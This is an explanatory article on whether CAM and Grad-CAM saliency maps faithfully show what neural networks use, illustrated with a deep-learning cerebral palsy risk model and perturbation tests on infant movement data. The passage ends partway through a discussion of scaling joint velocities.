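# Can perturbation tests show whether CAM and Grad-CAM saliency maps reflect what a model actually uses?

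## The question and the cerebral palsy example

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel of an image, a moment in a recording or a joint of a tracked body. The scores are meant to show how much each part mattered to the network's output. Class Activation Mapping (CAM) and Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) are two widely used ways of computing these maps, and both take a weighted sum of the values inside a late layer of the network. Researchers usually display the result as a heatmap over the input, and readers easily assume the hot regions are the evidence behind the prediction.

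A perturbation test checks that reading. The tester alters the parts of the input that the map scores high, separately alters the low-scoring parts, and compares how much the output changes. Such a test can show that a model responds to a specified change in its input. A bad result counts against the map, but a good result is not enough to validate it, since many different maps would pass the same test and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

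Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on an input, whether or not that behaviour makes medical sense. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a human expert. Suppose a map for a video of an infant highlights the wrists, but the network responds to the hips. A physiotherapist may find the map plausible, but it is unfaithful. A map that highlights jitter in the tracked position of the nose would look absurd, but it would be faithful if the network responds to that jitter.

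Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep such criteria separate and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be out of reach. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets the ideal that a saliency map should pick out every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Looking at a map cannot show whether it meets this ideal. The paper cites earlier experiments in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the network's parameters, so their maps could hardly depend on what the network had learned.

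A more sensible-looking map also does not imply a more sensible model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested models in a controlled setting with a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label for a reason unrelated to the task. More plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, and better-behaved models did not necessarily produce more plausible explanations. Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility because nobody can directly read a network's decision process. Researchers instead use proxies such as perturbation tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

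Even a perfectly faithful map would only describe what the model uses. This is easy to confuse with what distinguishes the classes in the data, or with what causes or marks the disease. For example, a network may give a higher risk when an infant's arms move slowly. Without using any network, researchers can measure whether the infants in the dataset who later developed the disease moved their arms more slowly. The network might ignore a real difference because other features carry the same information, or it might respond to a difference that comes from how one hospital filmed its patients. Clinical studies are needed to establish whether slow arm movement is a sign of brain injury in infants generally.

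A perturbation test gives direct evidence about the model and at most indirect evidence about anything else. This matters for the cerebral palsy example because the research behind it has a broader aim. The *DeepInMotion* project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) aims to discover new movement biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease. In *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) ran the perturbation tests with that aim and described the results as leads that still need clinical validation.

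### The test in miniature

Imagine a network that reads the movements of five joints and gives a predicted risk of 0.10. A saliency map assigns these attribution scores (the numbers are invented):

| Joint | Attribution score |
|---|---|
| Left wrist | 0.9 |
| Right wrist | 0.8 |
| Nose | 0.3 |
| Left knee | 0.2 |
| Right knee | 0.1 |

The tester slows both wrists to half speed and runs the network again. The predicted risk rises to 0.40, a change of 0.30. The tester then restores the wrists, slows the other three joints by the same factor, and gets 0.14, a change of 0.04. Slowing the high-scored joints changed the output much more than slowing the low-scored ones, as it should if the map is faithful. If the two changes had been reversed, the map would have ranked the joints badly, at least for slowing. Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep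 Learning Models*, applied this logic to the cerebral palsy model, reasoning that the prediction should change much more when important body points are altered than when unimportant ones are.

The favourable result supports only a narrow conclusion. Five joints can be ranked in 120 orders, and 12 of those put the wrists in the top two places. All 12 would have produced the same changes, 0.30 and 0.04, so the test cannot show whether the map ranks the two wrists in the right order, or the nose and knees in theirs. The result also applies only to slowing. The network might respond quite differently to a change in the angle of a limb, and slowing the two wrists but not the elbows could produce a movement that no infant makes. The tester can reduce some of these limits by varying the number of joints and the kind of change, but each new run still tests only one alteration.

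### From an infant's movements to a predicted risk

Cerebral palsy is a group of movement disorders caused by injury to the developing brain or by abnormal brain development. It affects between 1 and 4 in every 1,000 live births, according to *Towards universal early screening for cerebral palsy* (Spittle, Marschik and colleagues, 2025). Doctors typically diagnose it between 12 and 24 months of age, and later in some mild cases, although treatment can help most while the brain is most adaptable.

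The best clinical test for younger infants is the General Movements Assessment (GMA). A trained observer watches a video of the infant lying on its back and judges the quality of its spontaneous movements. At around three to five months, the observer looks for fidgety movements, which are small movements in many directions at the wrists, shoulders, hips, ankles and neck. Lars Adde, a physiotherapist in Trondheim who helped develop the model discussed below, compares them to "small dancing movements in the whole body" in Norwegian SciTech News' *When a baby's small movements have big consequences* (2026). Spittle and colleagues report that the absence of these movements at three to four months has a sensitivity of 95–98%, meaning nearly all infants who go on to develop cerebral palsy lack them. The assessment is not a diagnosis on its own, and observers need expensive training and constant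 practice.

Observers also judge the pattern as a whole rather than scoring each joint, so clinical practice provides no reference scores for checking a map of individual joints.

Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, built a model to do a similar job automatically. It works in stages:

1. A motion tracker finds 19 body points in every frame of the video, among them the nose, shoulders, wrists, knees and ankles. The points together form a moving skeleton. For simplicity all of them count as joints here, including the nose.
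2. Software brings the recordings to a common frame rate, smooths the motion, centres the skeleton on the pelvis and adjusts for the infant's size. It then cuts the sequence into windows of five seconds, each overlapping the one before by two and a half.
3. For each window the software computes three kinds of input: the position of each joint, its velocity (the change in position from one frame to the next) and the "bones", or distances between neighbouring points.
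4. These inputs enter a graph convolutional network, which updates each joint's features by mixing in those of the joints connected to it. The output is a number between 0 and 1, the predicted risk of cerebral palsy.

The complete model contains 70 such networks. The researchers kept 10 designs proposed by an automatic search and trained each on 7 splits of the development data. The predicted risk for a window is the median of the 70 outputs, and an infant's score is the median over all of the infant's windows. Infants who score above a fixed threshold count as positive. A saliency map for the whole model therefore has to combine 70 separate maps, which may disagree.

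Thirteen hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the United States filmed 557 infants at high risk of brain injury around birth, 84 of whom were later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. Groos and colleagues developed the model on 418 of the infants and tested it on the other 139, of whom 21 had the condition. The model flagged 15 of the 21, a sensitivity of 71.4%, and correctly cleared 111 of the 118 others, a specificity of 94.1%. The sensitivity is uncertain because there were so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.8% to 88.7%. The model found every infant who later could not walk, but only 58.3% of those with milder, ambulatory forms.

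On the same sample, two certified GMA observers reached a sensitivity of 70.0% and a specificity of 88.7%. The model's sensitivity was nearly identical because the researchers had set it in advance to match the observers'. The model's overall accuracy was 90.6% and the observers' was 85.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The observers' sensitivity was well below the 95–98% reported in the wider literature, which the researchers attribute partly to counting sporadic fidgety movements as normal and using a single recording per infant.

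The paper calls its test an external validation, which is somewhat generous because the 139 infants were a random quarter of the same pooled cohorts, balanced by study, country and type of cerebral palsy. The model was not trained on these infants, but it was trained on infants from the same hospitals, filmed under the same protocol. No outside group appears to have published a test of the model on a new cohort since then. One obstacle, which Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) point out in *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, is that the full model files are not public.

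Segado and colleagues' work with a different published model of infant movement suggests why outside tests matter. That model first scored 0.86 on a measure of how reliably it ranked affected infants above unaffected ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Segado and colleagues removed the overlap between training and test data, the score fell to 0.60. This drop is not evidence that the model of Groos and colleagues has the same fault, as they assigned whole infants to one set or the other. But it does make a single favourable test by a model's developers a weaker basis for clinical use.

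The Norwegian tool is still some way from clinical use. In January 2026, Norwegian SciTech News reported that the company set up to sell it had two employees and a mock-up, was looking for investors, and had not yet obtained medical device approval for it. Approval requires an explanation of how the AI reaches its decisions. In June 2026, Adde, Finserås and colleagues presented a software interface intended to give clinicians such explanations (*Towards early automated detection of cerebral palsy*).

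It is not obvious what those explanations should contain. Groos and colleagues did not investigate whether their model responds to fidgety movements, to other known features such as kicking and body symmetry, or to patterns that nobody has described. Saliency maps might answer this, but the perturbation results give some reason for caution. Pellano and colleagues found that, in high-risk windows, changing the speed of the low-scored joints moved the predicted risk more than changing the speed of the high-scored joints.

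### A map put to use without a test

Researchers have begun to build on such maps. In *Multimodal Fusion of Skeleton Dynamics and Clinical Gait Features*, Yang, Chen and He (2026) tried to grade the severity of cerebral palsy from videos of patients walking. Their data came from 1,026 patients at the first four levels of a standard five-level scale of motor function. They applied Grad-CAM to a graph convolutional network to find which joints it relied on, then used the resulting joint scores to choose the body regions for additional, hand-designed gait measurements.

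The eyes and nose received the highest scores, from 0.68 to 0.96, and the ankles the lowest, at 0.02. This order is surprising for a task about walking. Yang and colleagues took the head scores to reflect the importance of head posture, and suggested that ankle positions in a flat image are less informative than the angles and timings computed from them. Both explanations may be right, but the paper reports no perturbation test, comparison with random scores or other check of the map, so an unfaithful map is an equally plausible explanation. An obvious first test would have been to alter the head points, then the ankles, and compare the changes in the model's output.

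The final model's improved accuracy is little evidence of whether the Grad-CAM map was faithful. Adding 14 selected gait measurements raised accuracy from 65.29% to 70.86%, and under one way of combining the inputs, the 14 did better than the full set of 24, by 69.08% to 67.41%. But the researchers used clinical relevance, low redundancy and reliability in two-dimensional video as selection criteria alongside the map, and they did not try a set chosen without it. The best-performing version also used no measurements from the head or arms, the regions that Grad-CAM scored highest. Its 14 measurements cover the hips, knees and trunk, along with step length, walking speed and similar quantities.

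*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a paper on a different task, did include a check. It tested its Grad-CAM maps on 200 images by deleting pixels, highest scores first, and tracking the probability of the predicted sign. That probability averaged 0.081 over the deletion, compared with 0.211 when the pixels were deleted in random order. This is good evidence that the maps located pixels the network was sensitive to losing, but weaker evidence about how the network treats an intact photograph of a hand, because an image with missing pixels is itself an unusual input.

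## What CAM and Grad-CAM compute

CAM and Grad-CAM compute attribution scores from a late layer of the network rather than from the input, so what a score means depends on how the network turns that layer into a prediction.

### CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for image classifiers that end in global average pooling and a linear layer. The last convolutional layer produces many feature maps, one per channel, each with a value at every position of a coarse grid, for example 14 by 14. Global average pooling reduces each map to its average, and the linear layer computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of these averages.

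Write Aₖ(i) for the value of channel k at position i, Z for the number of positions, and wₖ for the weight that links channel k to the class of interest. Leaving out a constant term, the raw score is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) Σᵢ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i) ]

The bracket contains one number for each position, and that number is the CAM attribution score:

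CAM(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)

The raw score is therefore exactly the average of the CAM scores. (Zhou and colleagues sum the values instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale.) If every channel were zero at position i, S would fall by exactly CAM(i)/Z. Few heatmaps have such a clear meaning, but it covers only the last step of the network. It describes how values in the last layer affect the raw score. Those values may differ a good deal from the input at the same place, and the user sees a probability rather than the raw score.

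### Grad-CAM, and why the two often agree

Many networks have a different ending and so have no single weight for each channel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with one computed from gradients. The gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i) is the rate at which the raw score rises when channel k rises slightly at position i. Grad-CAM averages this rate over all positions and uses the result as the channel's weight:

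αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i)

Grad-CAM(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i) )

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. It can wait until the next part.

Suppose someone applies Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of a network that does have CAM's ending. In the formula for S, the value Aₖ(i) appears once, multiplied by wₖ/Z. Its gradient is therefore wₖ/Z, whatever the position. The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so

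αₖ = wₖ/Z

and Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i) = CAM(i)/Z. Every Grad-CAM score, before the ReLU, is the CAM score divided by the same positive constant. The ranking of positions is identical, and rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 removes the constant too.

The same holds when the positions are joints. Take three joints and two channels, with weights of 3 and −2 (the numbers are invented):

| | Hand | Shoulder | Head | Average |
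|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| CAM score | 10 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM score before the ReLU | 3.33 | 0.67 | −2 | 0.67 |

The hand's CAM score is 3×4 − 2×1 = 10. The average of the CAM scores over the three joints equals the raw score, 3×2 − 2×2 = 2. For Grad-CAM, the gradients at all three joints are 3/3 = 1 in channel 1 and −2/3 in channel 2, so the hand's score is 1×4 − (2/3)×1 = 3.33. When each method's scores are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, both methods give 1 for the hand, 0.5 for the shoulder and 0 for the head.

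Computing both maps for such a network repeats the same calculation, so agreement between them may help rule out a programming error but is not independent evidence that the network uses the top joints.

In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) compared CAM and Grad-CAM on EfficientGCN, a graph convolutional network that recognises actions such as clapping and jumping from skeletons of 25 joints. The raw scores differed, but both methods ranked the joints identically, and the scores nearly coincided after rescaling. α = w/Z predicts this pattern. The researchers concluded that the methods were essentially equivalent for this network. They favoured CAM for large datasets because it needs no gradients, and called for trials of more diverse methods.

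The results for the cerebral palsy model are more mixed. Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024) tested one network from each of the ensemble's ten designs in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*. The table below gives two of their measures for five designs. "Instability" is how much the map changes relative to a small change in joint positions. "Effect of top joints" is how far the prediction moves when the highest-ranked joints shift slightly, combined over every possible number of top joints.

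| Model | Instability, CAM | Instability, Grad-CAM | Effect of top joints, CAM | Effect of top joints, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.779 | 48.779 | 1.086 | 1.088 |
| 5 | 30.154 | 30.154 | 1.516 | 1.535 |
| 8 | 49.747 | 49.751 | 1.523 | 1.521 |
| 9 | 37.048 | 26.384 | 1.048 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 35.644 | 53.884 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

CAM and Grad-CAM are practically interchangeable in models 1, 5 and 8, and models 2, 3 and 6 look much the same. The two methods clearly differ in models 9 and 10, although in model 10 they differ mainly in the stability of the map. Models 4 and 7 fall in between.

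Where the maps differ, the networks or the software must violate some condition of the proof. For example, something other than a single linear layer may follow the pooling, or the software may have read the gradients at a different layer. The paper does not explain why the maps match for some models and differ for others, and the pooling types it lists are not enough to tell. Models 5 and 10 both use what it calls spatial pooling, while models 1, 8 and 9 use global pooling.

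The full ensemble's map gives each joint its median score across all 70 networks, so it combines networks where the methods coincide with networks where they do not. The resulting CAM and Grad-CAM maps can differ considerably. In a sample map from Pellano and colleagues' later study of velocity and angle, the joint with the highest CAM score, 0.53, had a Grad-CAM score of exactly 0. Across many windows, they found partial overlap between the methods and took it as a sign that both capture important movement cues. This is weak evidence, because we would expect some overlap from the arithmetic alone.

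### Negative evidence and the choice of class

In the example above, the head has a CAM score of −6, which means its last-layer values lower the raw score. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only the features that raise the score for the class of interest. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the regions that lower the "cat" score probably belong to the dog. The researchers also found that the maps located objects less well without the ReLU.

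Losing the negative scores can greatly affect the result of a perturbation test. After the ReLU, the head scores 0 and looks irrelevant. But setting its last-layer values to zero would raise the raw score from 2 to 4, while doing the same to the shoulder would only lower it from 2 to 1.33, so the head has three times the shoulder's influence. Leaving out the ReLU does not fix this by itself, because a ranking from highest to lowest still puts the head last. A test that records the size of each change but not its direction would then show a large effect from a supposedly unimportant joint, and the map would seem to fail even though its signed scores were correct.

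This problem has two easy remedies. If the signed scores are available, the tester can rank joints by the absolute values of their scores. Otherwise the tester can compute a second map with the sign of the gradients reversed, a method Selvaraju and colleagues proposed to show what counts against a class. In the example, the second map gives 0 for the hand, 0 for the shoulder and 2 for the head. *Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) used both the ReLU and the reversed gradients on skeleton networks.

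Pellano and colleagues' formulas for the cerebral palsy model do not include a ReLU, but some step that the papers do not describe probably set negative scores to 0. They describe the scores as running from 0 to 1, and their sample map, which shows medians across 70 networks, has a score of exactly 0 at 2 of the 19 joints under CAM and at 7 under Grad-CAM. Rescaling each network's map so that its lowest score is 0 would normally create one zero per network, or 70 in total. For the median to be 0 at seven joints, at least 36 networks would need a zero at each of them, which makes at least 252 zeros. In a low-risk window, a zero is therefore ambiguous, because the joint could have had no influence or could have done much to keep the risk low.

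A map computed from only one class's score can also be misleading. Suppose a network produces two raw scores, S₁ for cerebral palsy and S₀ for no cerebral palsy, and converts them to probabilities with a softmax. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^−(S₁−S₀)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. A joint that adds 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted risk, but a map computed from S₁ alone would give that joint a high value. A map meant to explain the predicted risk should use S₁ − S₀, which for CAM means subtracting the weights for no cerebral palsy from the weights for cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy networks end in a softmax, and the published formulas use the weights or gradients of a single target class.

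### When averaged gradients mislead

In a network with the ending CAM requires, the gradient within a channel is the same at every position, so averaging it loses no information. In other networks, the gradient can vary between positions. For example, suppose one channel has values (1, 1, 1) at the hand, shoulder and head, and gradients (3, −3, 0). The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 0 and produces a blank map. But slightly raising the channel's value at the hand would increase the raw score, and the same change at the shoulder would reduce it.

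Averaging can also give a positive score to joints that don't affect the raw score. If the gradients are (3, 0, 0), their average is 1, so Grad-CAM gives all three joints a score of 1, even though the shoulder and head values have no effect.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to drop the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

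HiResCAM(i) = Σₖ [∂S/∂Aₖ(i)] × Aₖ(i)

In the two examples it gives (3, −3, 0) and (3, 0, 0), as it should.

The argument for HiResCAM concerns networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. This layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so S = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ(i) Aₖ(i), again leaving out a constant. The gradient of S with respect to Aₖ(i) is wₖ(i), so the HiResCAM scores are the terms the network adds up to get S, grouped by position. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's separate weights with their average, so the sum of its scores may not match anything the network computed. In networks that end the way CAM requires, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map, up to scale.

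The guarantee applies only at the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. Draelos and Carin say that for other networks, including those with several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has been proved to highlight only relevant places.

The researchers also measured the distance between Grad-CAM maps and the network's own terms, using 1,449 ordinary photographs and two networks with the required ending. The average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the object and the network. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, but this is not an experimental finding, because the researchers defined the correct map by the same formula that HiResCAM uses. The experiment does show that Grad-CAM's discrepancy occurs in practice.

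People may well prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed paid volunteers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and object, without saying which was which. For most kinds of object, the volunteers judged Grad-CAM's highlighting to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For airplanes, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 60% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. A smooth patch over the airplane looks like a plausible explanation even if the network relied on only part of the airplane.

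Selvaraju and colleagues had offered some evidence for Grad-CAM's faithfulness from a perturbation test. They masked one patch at a time in 2,510 images and recorded how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM scores was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM did better than the methods they compared it with, including CAM at 0.208, but a correlation of 0.254 is low enough to be consistent with the errors that averaging can cause.

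### From images to skeletons

Researchers adapted CAM and Grad-CAM from image pixels to skeleton joints soon after they began applying graph networks to movement. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2018) introduced ST-GCN, the first graph network for skeleton sequences. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) adapted CAM and Grad-CAM to graphs of molecules. Pope and colleagues (2019) compared graph versions of several saliency methods and found Grad-CAM the most suitable for graphs of moderate size, according to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022). *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Robust Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) adapted CAM to skeletons, and Das and Ortega (2022) adapted Grad-CAM to them, scoring each joint in each frame.

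The same formulas apply, but position i is now one joint at one moment. Averaging over the frames gives a single score per joint. However, before CAM or Grad-CAM is applied, the graph convolutions have already mixed the values of connected joints using learned weights, and a similar operation has mixed values from nearby frames.

A chain of three joints, hand–shoulder–head, is enough to show the consequence. Let each layer replace a joint's value with the plain average of itself and its direct neighbours, and let the input be 6 at the hand and 0 elsewhere:

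| | Hand | Shoulder | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After two layers | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |

After two layers the head has a value of 1, all of which came from the hand. With a positive weight, CAM would give the head a positive score even though the head's own input was 0. The score correctly describes the last layer, but it doesn't mean that the network detected something in the head's movement.

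Real networks mix signals far more than this. ST-GCN stacks ten graph convolutional layers, so a signal can travel up to ten connections along the skeleton. Mixing is therefore one possible explanation for why the maps in the cerebral palsy results scored the head and shoulders high in high-risk windows, even though changing their movement hardly affected the predicted risk.

### Seeing through walls

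In most networks, nobody knows which parts of the input have no influence. For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) therefore built a network that could not use the bottom of an image. They started from VGG16, a standard image classifier, and removed its final pooling step so that the last feature maps had 14 rows. Then they permanently set to zero all the weights linking the lowest 9 rows to the rest of the network.

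The wall blocks a smaller share of the image than of the last layer, because convolution mixes neighbouring pixels, and pixels near the edge of the blocked area can still affect the rows that the network uses. The researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. This "dead zone" covers 24% of the image. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the right answer among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the wall.

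The test used two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. One set was made by splicing together pairs of real photographs, and the other came from an image generator. Each map received a score from 0 to 100 for its strength inside the dead zone relative to the whole map (the ratio of the two root-sum-of-squares values).

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
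|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correct value is 0. A map that coloured the whole image evenly would score about 49 (100 × √0.24). Grad-CAM therefore favoured the part of the image visible to the network, but it still put substantial heat on an animal outside that part. EigenCAM scored slightly worse than the evenly coloured map.

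This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. If a channel responds to fur and the network uses that channel in the top rows, its positive weight applies everywhere, including over the fur at the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. If the lower half is blocked and the convolutional layer has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the blocked half. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, which is why the experiment was needed.

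Grad-CAM passed the earlier tests of whether a map depends on the network's parameters, but a map can pass those tests and still highlight the wrong places.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM left the lowest 61% of the image blank, although only the lowest 24% could not influence the prediction. Pixels in the 37% between could influence it through the convolutions. HiResCAM correctly identified which last-layer positions the network used. The error came from stretching the small grid of those positions over the image as if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it.

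A perturbation test can detect the false highlights directly, because changing the dead zone cannot affect the output. But the tester would have to alter only that region. Altering everything Grad-CAM highlights would also change the visible animal, and the large resulting effect would hide the mistake.

### One score for several kinds of movement

The cerebral palsy networks process position, velocity and bone inputs in three separate branches and merge them before the last layer. CAM and Grad-CAM then give each joint a single score. If the wrist scores 0.9, the network may have responded to the wrist's speed, position or distance from the elbow, and the score would be the same in each case. Finding out which property mattered requires changing each one separately.

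The map can instead be computed earlier, inside each branch. Tempel and colleagues did this in two skeleton networks with four branches, one of which handled acceleration. One network recognised everyday actions and the other predicted cerebral palsy in infants. They compared Grad-CAM maps from the branches with a map from the end of the main, merged part of the network. The rank correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.16, so the maps were almost unrelated. They concluded that Grad-CAM is poorly suited to dividing importance among the inputs, and recommended SHAP, a slower method that gives each input feature a share of the output.

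For the infant network, a branch map could disagree with the reference map and still be right. The reference map came from an attention layer that picks out important moments and then activates all the joints together, and using it to choose which joints to perturb gave erratic results. A map from another layer of the main part agreed with it no better than the branch maps did, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer can thus change the ranking of joints completely, so a report of a Grad-CAM result should say which layer it used.

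The stability results also cannot show whether the maps reflect what the model uses. In their 2024 study of the ensemble, Pellano and colleagues recommended Grad-CAM for finding signs of cerebral palsy related to joint velocity, because its maps changed less than CAM's when the velocity input changed slightly. But a map could be stable under such changes because the network ignores velocity.

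## Choosing the joints and scaling their velocity and angle

A single score per joint cannot separate speed from range of movement, so Pellano and colleagues edited the movement itself in their 2025 study. They used the maps to split the 19 joints into two groups: the top-k joints, which seemed important, and all the others. They then changed the speed or limb angles of one group at a time and ran the cerebral palsy model again.

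### From maps to two groups of joints

The researchers began by selecting windows. The ensemble's 70 networks each predict a risk for every window. A window counts as "very low risk" if the 75th percentile of these predictions is below the model's decision threshold, and as "very high risk" if the 25th percentile is above it. The researchers discarded all other windows because a substantial share of the networks fell on each side of the threshold.

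The infants used to develop the model had 26,294 very low-risk windows and 5,204 very high-risk ones, while the test infants had 5,782 and 987. Groos and colleagues had cut the test recordings into 14,697 windows, so if the later study used the same cuts, the filter removed more than half of them. It removed only about 30% of the development windows, probably because each development infant was in the training data of 60 of the 70 networks. For the perturbation tests, the researchers drew 493 very high-risk and 493 very low-risk windows from the test infants. The results therefore describe the model only where its networks largely agree. "Low" and "high" refer to the model's predictions, so a very low-risk window may come from an infant who later developed cerebral palsy.

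Each joint in each window likewise has 70 attribution scores. A joint counts as clearly low if the 75th percentile of its scores is below a cut-off, and clearly high if the 25th percentile is above it. The cut-off was about 0.29 for CAM and 0.17 for Grad-CAM. Under CAM, a wrist with 25th and 75th percentiles of 0.05 and 0.20 is clearly low, one with 0.35 and 0.60 is clearly high, and one with 0.20 and 0.40 is neither.

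The researchers took these cut-offs from the test infants, using the lowest mean score among 70% of those classified as having cerebral palsy. They otherwise used only development infants to select the joints. Two cut-offs are unlikely to leak much information from the test set into the choice of joints, but setting them on the development infants would have prevented any leak.

For the low-risk group, a joint's importance is the share of windows in which it scored clearly low, and for the high-risk group, the share in which it scored clearly high.

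To select a group of joints from these shares, the researchers had to cut the ranking somewhere. They used two automatic rules and kept only the joints that both selected. In an invented example, six joints have shares of 90%, 80%, 70%, 30%, 25% and 20%. The first rule, knee detection, looks for the place where a falling curve flattens. A straight line from the first share to the last would pass through 48% at the fourth joint, whose actual share is 18 points lower, the largest gap below the line. If the rule keeps everything up to this knee, it selects four joints. The second rule, k-means with two clusters, divides the shares so that each is as close as possible to the average of its cluster. It puts 90%, 80% and 70% in the upper cluster and the rest in the lower. Both rules select the first three joints, so only those are kept.

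K-means set to two clusters always returns two, even if the shares decline evenly without a clear gap. Joints with one vote are grouped with joints that have none, so "all others" means only that the joints were not selected. Some of them may have scored nearly as high as the top-k joints.

The procedure produced four groups of top-k joints:

| | Low-risk windows | High-risk windows |
|---|---|---|
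| CAM | Arms and right leg | Head segment |
| Grad-CAM | Right leg and right hip | Head, neck and shoulders |

### What the groups represent

In high-risk windows, a top-k joint has a high score for cerebral palsy. In low-risk windows, it has a low score, which Pellano and colleagues treat as a contribution to the low-risk prediction. But a low score can also mean that the joint has little effect on the prediction. Groos and colleagues, who introduced the colour code for these maps, used green for joints that contribute little or nothing to the predicted risk. Suppose the network ignores the left ankle, so that its score is close to 0 in every window. The ankle would then score clearly low in every low-risk window, and the selection rule would rank it as the most important joint. A map with reversed gradients would help distinguish such a joint from one that keeps the predicted risk low.

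The groups also suggest that the maps may hardly depend on the prediction. The joints that stand out for low scores in low-risk windows are in the limbs and hip, and those that stand out for high scores in high-risk windows are in or near the head. A map that ranked the head highest and the limbs lowest in every window would produce much the same pattern. In the sample map discussed earlier, the five joints of the head segment average 0.41 under Grad-CAM and the other 14 average 0.09, although no joint scored clearly high. That map covers only one window, so it is weak evidence. An easy check would be to count how often the head also scores high in low-risk windows.

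Group size also complicates the comparison. In high-risk windows, CAM's top-k group is the five head joints, and the rest of the body has 14. Even if every joint mattered equally, altering 14 would probably move the prediction more than altering five. A fairer test would compare the five head joints with many random groups of five.

The researchers chose each set of joints once, from the development windows, and used it for every test window in the same risk group. This prevents noise in a test window's map from affecting which joints the software alters, but it also means that the study did not test individual maps. Two infants in the same risk group may have quite different maps, yet the software alters the same joints in both. A clinician would be looking at one infant's map, and a good result for the group would not show that this map is faithful.

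In their 2024 study of the same model, Pellano and colleagues ranked the joints separately for each window and tested every group size from 1 to 19. With 50 random shifts for each group, this required about 1,850 altered versions of a window for each saliency method. The velocity test with fixed groups needs only 20. This may partly explain why the later study could cover 986 windows, compared with 160 in the 2024 study.

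### Changing the speed

To base the edits on speeds that infants actually reach, Pellano and colleagues measured the usual range first. For each joint and risk group, they took the 5th and 95th percentiles of velocity in the development windows as a reference. They then computed two factors for each joint in each test window:

minimum factor = reference 5th percentile / the window's 5th percentile

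maximum factor = reference 95th percentile / the window's 95th percentile

If an elbow's 5th percentile is 0.002 in the window and 0.001 in the reference, its minimum factor is 0.5. At half speed, its slowest moments would match those in the reference. A joint is almost still at such moments, so the factor is a ratio of two very small numbers that a little tracking noise could change considerably.

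Scaling each joint's velocity by a different factor would distort the limbs. Suppose the elbow moved at 0.5 times its recorded speed and the wrist at 0.8 times. Two seconds into the window, the elbow would be where it was at 1.0 second in the recording, and the wrist where it was at 1.6 seconds. The distance between them might not match the length of a real forearm.

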